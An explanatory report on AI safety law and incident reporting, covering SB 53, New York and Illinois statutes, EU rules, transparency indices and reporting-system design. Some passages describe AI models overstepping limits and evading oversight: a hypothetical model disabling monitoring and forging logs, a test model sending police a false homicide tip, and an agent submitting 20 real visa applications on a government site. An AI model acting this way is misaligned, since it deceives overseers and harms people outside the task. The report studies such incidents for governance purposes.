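California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly text of the 2026 rewrite, requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these topics, which gives a regulator slightly stronger grounds to challenge a company that offers generalities.

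In all three states, each company, rather than the state, sets its own thresholds. The company can be fined for ignoring them, because failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. This makes a formerly voluntary promise a legal duty, which one developer has already been accused of breaching. It also rewards vagueness, because a promise of only "appropriate safeguards" is hard to break.

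SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that says its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests has probably broken the law if its own tests showed 80%, but probably not if its engineers got the 99% figure through an understandable mistake in scoring the tests. The state's attorney general would need the test records to tell these cases apart, so the ban is most useful against companies whose records someone can obtain.

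A developer must publish a report on a new model when it "deploys" the model, which all three laws define as making it available to a third party. A model that only the company's employees use never requires a public report. For such models, a large developer in California sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In New York, the developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. The summaries stay confidential in all three states.

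Developers may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers of the redacted version can't check the explanation, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside assessor to confirm that the missing passages were unimportant.

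Regulators in the EU receive more information than those in California, but the public is entitled to less. A company that signs the Code gives the AI Office its full framework and, by the time a model reaches the market, a report on that model's risks and safeguards. The company publishes summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Act itself doesn't require companies to disclose their security protocols to the public, according to a UC Davis blog post on state AI laws.

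### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a developer to report four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

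The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

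New York and Illinois use the same four categories. Under all of them, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft. (SB 53's section on protecting employees who report dangers has a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage, but that definition doesn't apply to companies' own reporting duty.) The harm from stolen weights might come a year later, when a report would be much less useful.

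Only the fourth category can clearly apply before anyone is harmed. Suppose a model used inside the company switches off a monitoring tool and forges the log to hide it. This is deception against the developer outside a test, but the company must report it only if the incident also shows a *materially* increased catastrophic risk, and the company makes that judgement first. If the company decides that the increase was slight, it files no report, and the state doesn't learn that the company made this decision.

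The definition covers almost no everyday harms. Larch, the invented company whose chatbot gave about 1,400 unsafe replies a month to people at risk of suicide, would not have to file an incident report with California about those replies. A fraud made up of many small thefts would not require a report either.

The AI Act covers much more. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot's replies contributed to a user's suicide, its developer could have to report the death to the AI Office, although it might dispute whether the chatbot "led to" it. Signatories to the Code also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including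 the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

### When the clock starts

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule but cut the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. They are also clearer about when that period starts, which is, at the latest, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose that engineers find altered monitoring logs on March 1, have good grounds by March 3 to think a model forged them in a dangerous way, and confirm it on March 12. The report is due on March 6 in New York and Illinois. In California, the due date depends on when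 the company "discovered" the incident, a word SB 53 doesn't define. The report is due on March 18 if discovery means having good grounds, but on March 27 if it means confirmation. Companies will presumably prefer the later date.

The report can be very short. California's reporting system must collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to explain the cause or give a plan to prevent a repeat, and a developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 gives it no power of its own to demand documents.

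Under the Code's more detailed timetable, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The duty to follow up probably matters more than whether the first report is due in three days or fifteen, because early reports usually contain mistakes.

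### Europe's separate duties for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines, separate from the Code's, for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or built into certain regulated products. The company that supplies the system must report the incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The deadline is ten days if someone died and two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

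If a software firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on another company's general-purpose model, and the tool unlawfully rejects older applicants, Article 73 requires the software firm to report it. Article 55 separately requires the model's developer to report to the AI Office if its model poses systemic risk and is involved in a serious incident, and this duty already applies.

The software firm's duty doesn't apply yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

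### What the public will see of incidents

SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. California's legislature reasoned that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is plausible for a report that explains how someone got past a safeguard, but the exemption applies just as fully to reports that contain no dangerous information.

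Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, instead of the reports themselves. It must anonymize and combine the information. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, companies decided their worst events didn't meet the definition, or someone failed to report. If it lists two, a customer choosing between two chatbots won't be able to tell whether either company was responsible.

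California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Members of the public may also submit reports of critical safety incidents, though the office doesn't have to review them.

New York will add a modest public register of large developers. Each must file a statement with the state naming its main owners and a contact person, and renew it every two years. The state's new office, whose job is to administer the law, will publish the list of developers that have filed, and those companies will pay the office's running costs. In California, the Office of Emergency Services handles incident reports alongside its other work.

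### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first law in the United States to require outside audits of frontier developers. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that are public only in redacted form. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

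The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material departures from the rules, and the state of the developer's internal controls. It must also name who did the audit and describe what they examined and how they managed conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. This will give outsiders a named auditor's conclusion about documents they can't read, which no other American law provides.

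But the auditor checks compliance rather than safety, so a company that faithfully follows a framework with weak thresholds should pass. The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, which leaves out incident reporting, covered in the next section. An auditor might still come across an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but the law doesn't require the auditor to look for one.

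Illinois officials may not see much more than the public does. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request the auditor's report, but the law allows the developer to redact that copy too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public disclosure. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain the full text sometimes, but the law doesn't specify how.

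### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

A federal law could replace much of this or add to it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the same day. As introduced, the bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it defined incidents more broadly than the states do. Developers would have had to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt.

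The July bill would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan presented this as a compromise. The sponsors had narrowed an earlier draft so that states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. That change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected.

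In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. He also wanted to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). His request followed an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

By December 4 Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an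 advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before even internal use, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government had actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. None of the bills is law, so for now they add nothing to what developers have to publish or report.

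The White House Accord is further along because companies have already agreed to it. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before some of the standards those auditors might apply are settled. A company that misses the December deadline will have broken a promise to the president, but it will not have violated a statute.

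### Starting narrow or widening the rules

In August 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies covered by SB 53, called on California to amend the law. Whether a law like this should stay narrow depends partly on what lawmakers expected officials to do with the reports.

A narrow definition of what must be reported helps keep the number of reports manageable for the regulator. If California required a report for every harmful reply, Larch alone would file about 47 a day, and the regulator could miss a serious warning among them. Companies that feared a fine would probably report doubtful cases too, adding to the total. A narrow definition also spares small developers. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind that frontier.

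The politics also favored a narrow law. SB 53 became law where the more demanding SB 1047 had not, and the fines in New York's bill were cut by 90% before it became law. Because SB 53 was modest, other states could copy it, and a developer can now write much the same framework for all of them. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

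The best argument for widening the reporting rules comes from SB 53's findings, where legislators wrote that reporting would keep the authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks" and help them respond as dangerous capabilities appear. Yet three of the four kinds of reportable incident count only if someone has been harmed. To learn about emerging risks, the authorities need to hear about stolen weights before anyone uses them, and about a model that escaped its test environment even if it did no damage.

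The risk of overloading officials is a weak reason not to require reports of stolen frontier weights or escapes from containment. These incidents should be rare, and if they turn out to be common, officials urgently need to know. A separate report for each bad chatbot reply could overload officials, so a state could ask for monthly counts of those replies and keep individual reports for deaths and other severe outcomes. It could also set different deadlines for different harms, as the EU's Code does, instead of leaving all harms short of a catastrophe outside the law.

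By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and changing that definition would take a new act of the legislature. New York's office has more discretion. It can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including information about what happened after an incident. It may also require developers to send it their frameworks, which would give it a record of their thresholds.

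## How complete and accurate are the disclosures companies make now?

New laws will eventually give officials more information, but the public still depends mostly on what companies publish about themselves. Three groups have scored those publications. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their main models, from training data to customers' use. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, gives companies letter grades for their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

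| | Transparency index | White House commitments | FLI safety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| Rubric | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 37 indicators in six areas, with a grade for each area |
| Evidence | Public documents, plus reports that seven companies wrote for the index | Companies' own publications to December 31, 2024 | Public information and survey answers to June 3, 2026 |
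| Scorers | The researchers | The researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Average | 40.69 out of 100 | 53% | 1.27 out of 4.3 |
| Highest | IBM, 95 | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 2.66 (C+) |
| Lowest | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Apple, 13% | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

A company's rank depends a lot on which of the three rubrics a reader uses, because they measure different things. OpenAI came first of 16 on the White House promises, second of nine in FLI's index and seventh of 13 in the transparency index. The first two studies aren't fully independent, because they share two authors, one of whom, Rishi Bommasani, also helped lead the California report that shaped SB 53.

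### Why the transparency score fell

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can be built on. Wan and colleagues use 100 one-point indicators: 34 on the resources that go into such a model (data, labor, computing power), 30 on the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 on its distribution and use. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

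The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The drop in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less, because the researchers had changed both the questions and the companies. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. The new indicators cover topics such as artificially generated training data, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers. The researchers also made some old indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for a description of its model's abilities as vague as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. It also has to publish the code and prompts to get credit for a test that outsiders can repeat.

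Four companies entered the index for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) and averaged only 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell about six points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the index overall. Some of the nine companies' scores changed much more. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The stricter questions must account for some of the six-point drop, but it's hard to say how much.

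Better evidence of growing secrecy comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they used to publish. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, once gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but no longer gives a figure. Meta listed the kinds of behavior it restricted in Llama 2, but it published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

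The 2025 edition, the latest, covers models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The researchers finished it before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging the new laws but no evidence about whether they work.

### What companies leave out

Companies disclosed least about their training data. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for describing its size, languages and subject matter, or for letting outsiders see or recreate it. They also scored low on disclosing how people use their models (25%), the computing power used in training (26%), and who uses the models and for what (29%).

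The companies averaged 32% on risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published any evidence of how well these worked, and none published enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that nearly all leading developers report scores on tests of ability, while reporting on tests of responsible behavior is sparse.

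Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index and averaged 54 points. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, and those companies averaged 25. One reason for the gap is that companies have information outsiders can't find. On 59% of the indicators about a model's resources, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. But secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues compared the groups on six items that are public by nature, such as whether a company releases its model's weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these and the others 3.5. This much narrower gap suggests that writing the report accounts for a good part of the advantage, though six items make a rough test.

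Companies could also respond to their draft scores, which raised scores by an average of 9.71 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. So a score partly measures how much staff time a company will spend on the index. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

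### Promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues found that the companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Apple's total was 13%, partly because it joined in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Some of the zeros on theft are weak evidence of poor security. Several of the 11 companies mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect, and Meta was giving its main models' weights away. Others may have had good security but not disclosed it. When Wan and colleagues later asked about protection against theft, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time because of the index.

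Wang and colleagues still think it is fair to judge companies on published evidence, because the companies made their promises in public and can raise their scores by publishing more. For the same reason, the researchers used only the companies' own documents and excluded news reports and leaks. A drawback is that if a newspaper revealed that a company had abandoned its safety testing, the company could keep its point for testing as long as its old description was still online.

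### Incident reporting in FLI's index

FLI's July 2026 index is the most recent of the three and comes closest to measuring whether companies behave well. FLI's staff gathered evidence on nine companies and gave it to seven experts, who decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. No company got an overall grade above C+. FLI publishes the average grades but not each expert's, so readers can inspect the evidence but can't retrace how the panel reached its grades. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing also have little to do with safety documents. One is whether a company answered FLI's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

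The evidence on incident reporting is more useful than the grades. For the previous edition, in winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one that describes how it identifies incidents, who takes charge of the response, and how it reports to the authorities within the legal deadlines. Google DeepMind said only that it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a danger threshold and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Meta promised to update its published report on a model after a major incident. FLI found nothing from xAI or Mistral. For the three Chinese companies, it cited national rules that require them to report unlawful AI-generated content but don't deal directly with catastrophic risks.

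Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to tell one another about serious threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information. It didn't say which members had shared it or what kinds of incident it covered, so outsiders can't check the claim.

Based on OpenAI's own survey answer, FLI's index listed the company as having "no written requirement to notify any external body". But SB 53 had required OpenAI to report critical safety incidents to California since January, and the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May includes a part called "External reporting" in its section on critical safety incidents. FLI sent out its survey on April 20, so OpenAI may have answered before the framework appeared, or it may have thought the question was about something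 else. Either way, a reader who relied on the index would have misunderstood OpenAI's written policy.

### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

Public documents are most useful if outsiders can catch a broken promise by reading them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, tried to do this in September 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the nonprofit alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

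In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, with safeguards for each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks.

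OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had published its "Critical" rating for Astra, but much weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of that risk.

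Anyone can read the system cards and confirm that the tiers are missing, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI broke the law. If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, it may have followed its framework, and the dispute would be about whether the system cards met SB 53's separate requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it failed to do what its framework said it would. Outsiders can't tell which happened without OpenAI's internal records.

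An earlier complaint was even harder to judge from outside. In February 2026 the Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had reached the "High" level for cyber risk and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the report released with the model, OpenAI had said that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. To judge this defense, an outsider would have to interpret the ambiguous wording and then test how independently the model could work.

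California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, has made no publicly known finding on either complaint. A court could impose penalties of at most $3 million for three violations.

The September complaint is a partial success for public documents. The Midas Project could find the gap because OpenAI's commitment was specific: it named four risks and three tiers, and it applied to every new model. OpenAI could now avoid the problem in future releases either by publishing the tiers or by deleting them from the framework and publishing a justification.

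### What a high score leaves open

Wan and colleagues give a company a point in the transparency index for disclosing a piece of information, or for saying that it doesn't have the information and naming whoever does, so a point doesn't always mean that readers have learned the fact. This is fair to a company that rents its computers and can't measure their energy use, but it produces some odd results. Writer got full marks for disclosing usage data, although it says it lacks key information about how its customers use its models. Anthropic, which had published an analysis of a million conversations, got 60%.

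The totals are also a poor guide to safety. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing how much water training used counts as much as disclosing whether anyone tested the model for risks before release. A company could miss all 17 indicators on risks, safeguards trained into the model and monitoring after release, and still score 83. Writer's total of 72 was about twice OpenAI's 35, but OpenAI did better on both risks (60% against 40%) and safeguards (80% against 40%). For readers interested in harm, the scores on risks, safeguards and monitoring are more useful than the totals.

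Companies can also tailor their answers to the index's rubric. In 2025 the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the samples' format. Wan and colleagues present this as progress, because the answers became easier to compare and addressed the question more directly. They want the index to change companies' behavior as well as measure it, and they cite the gains of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that it can. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, rather than on industry-wide pressures. The scores support this, since IBM earned every point on training data and computing power while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Tailoring answers to the rubric does little harm if the rubric asks for something useful, such as the code behind a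 safety test, but it does more if a company can satisfy the rubric with a paragraph that nobody can check.

None of the three studies tests whether the companies' statements are true. FLI says it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. It tries to work around the problem by choosing indicators with meaningful public evidence. Its panel argues that the industry needs outside verification because self-governance is no longer credible.

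The lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters shows how much this assumption can hide. FLI's panel gave Anthropic the highest grade in the June 2026 index, which listed the company's filters of this kind among the industry's constructive efforts. Anthropic didn't disclose the lapse until August.

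## How should an incident reporting system be built so that failures are not repeated?

Reporting starts when somebody notices that something went wrong, as Anthropic did before disclosing the lapse in its bioweapon filters. Reporting prevents a repeat only if people then keep the evidence, work out the cause, fix it and warn others who might make the same mistake. Information can get lost at any of these steps, as two other Anthropic incidents from 2026 illustrate.

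### A false police tip, step by step

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticized the roughly two-month delay.

Most of that delay came before detection. Legal deadlines such as New York's 72 hours start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a tighter deadline would have saved days rather than months.

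*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how developers look for incidents in several layers. Fast filters screen each exchange as it happens, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for what both missed. Automated monitoring still has large gaps. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But outsiders can report an AI incident only if they can tell that AI was involved, which a police officer probably can't do from reading a tip.

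Incidents can also be missed during triage, when staff sort the alerts. Suppose a monitor scans a million agent sessions, ten of which contain something serious. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, staff will receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them will be real. People who find nothing in the first few hundred may stop reading carefully. Companies also have no common scale of severity, so one may escalate an event that another would dismiss. Governments face the same problem when they triage the reports they receive, and the Carnegie study by Ziosi and others lists triage among the design choices California makes in implementing SB 53.

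An investigator then needs to know what instructions the model had, which tools and permissions it could use, what it did at each step, and who had changed or approved the safeguards. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no July logs left by late September. But keeping every log puts users' privacy at risk, because logs often contain private conversations, and researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes identify people in data even after a company has removed their names.

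The US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on such incidents in October 2026. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) treats notifying the affected parties, the government and the public as three separate practices. Separating them makes sense because each audience needs different information. The Philadelphia police needed to know at once that the tip was false, while other developers would want to know how a model under test could reach a live police tip line.

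A useful first report can be short. Sidhu and colleagues would ask only for what a company can reasonably know early on: which system was involved, how it was being used, the type and rough extent of the harm, and the suspected causes. The company would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and a reference number would link the first report to later ones. For the police tip, "unknown" might have been the right answer under causes for the first week. The European Commission's template also asks when an incident started, when it ended and when the company detected it. Without the detection date, nobody could tell whether a report was late because monitoring was slow or because legal review was. The template doesn't define "end", though, which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

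Later reports should explain the cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for investigating incidents involving AI agents. It examines the system itself (its training, for example), its circumstances (such as the tools it could reach) and its errors of understanding. A model might file a false tip because its training rewarded finishing tasks by any means, because someone had connected a test environment to the real internet, or because the model mistook a fictional murder for a real one. Each cause would need a different fix, and cutting the internet connection would not correct the training or the misunderstanding.

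The second Anthropic incident shows why the repair matters. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, so nothing done after May prevented a repeat. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The October guidance asks developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work.

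### What counts as an incident

The visa applications hurt nobody, and whether they count as an incident depends on the definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts events in which AI leads to actual harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, so the applications probably don't qualify. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run outside government, also accepts "near harm", which might include them.

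They fit best under NIST's newer term, "control incident", which is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a criminal had tricked the model into filing the forms by hiding instructions on a web page, it would not be a control incident, because someone had directed the model's actions. The guidance also defines a "control near miss" as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

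Researchers separate incidents from the flaws that make them possible. A test environment with an unintended route to the internet is a flaw, or "issue", even if no model ever uses it. An outside expert may find the flaw long before it causes an incident, so a system that accepts only incident reports will miss some of the most useful warnings.

Incidents are hard to count even with an agreed definition. The visa applications could count as one incident, two (May and August) or twenty, so two databases could record the same events accurately and have totals that differ by a factor of 20. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with how to count one model's failure when it harms many people slightly.

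### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies how nine American industries handle incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It reduces the design of a reporting system to seven choices. The table applies these to aviation's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and to a very different scheme, the crash reporting for automated vehicles run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

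| Design choice | Aviation (ASRS) | Automated vehicles (NHTSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Accountability for defects |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines | 106 named companies to their regulator |
| Type of incident (safety, security or rights) | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger got | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Crashes |
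| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Removed from the report | Published |
| What happens afterwards | Warnings about hazards | Publication, and sometimes investigation or a recall |

An AI incident reporting system would need to cover more types of incident than either scheme. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants violates their rights without injuring anyone, and most safety reporting systems have no category for such a case. Security incidents may need different handling from safety incidents, because a public description of an unpatched weakness can help attackers.

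An AI incident reporting system should take reports from several groups, because evidence about incidents is scattered among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users. Reports of pesticide injuries can reach the authorities through farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, since no single group sees every injury. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation authorities learn of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7%.

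Vague or narrow reporting rules make it easier for companies to avoid disclosing problems. Some US states exempted companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that problems were safety-related, and one later recalled vehicles for those same problems.

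Mandatory reporting can also change how companies behave. One study found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the requirement deterred careless security. But duplicate rules cause problems. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, and the information they collect is hard to combine.

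### Aviation's near misses and automated cars' crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots and airlines, gave NASA the job of running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes identifying details from reports, and the FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. A pilot who misreads an altitude and narrowly avoids another aircraft can therefore describe the mistake frankly. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, some containing information that no other source had.

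NASA's aviation reporting system has been difficult to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that a system for AI would do much better. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The industry also has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs. And harm from a general-purpose model can occur in a hospital, bank or school, where staff don't think of themselves as working in AI.

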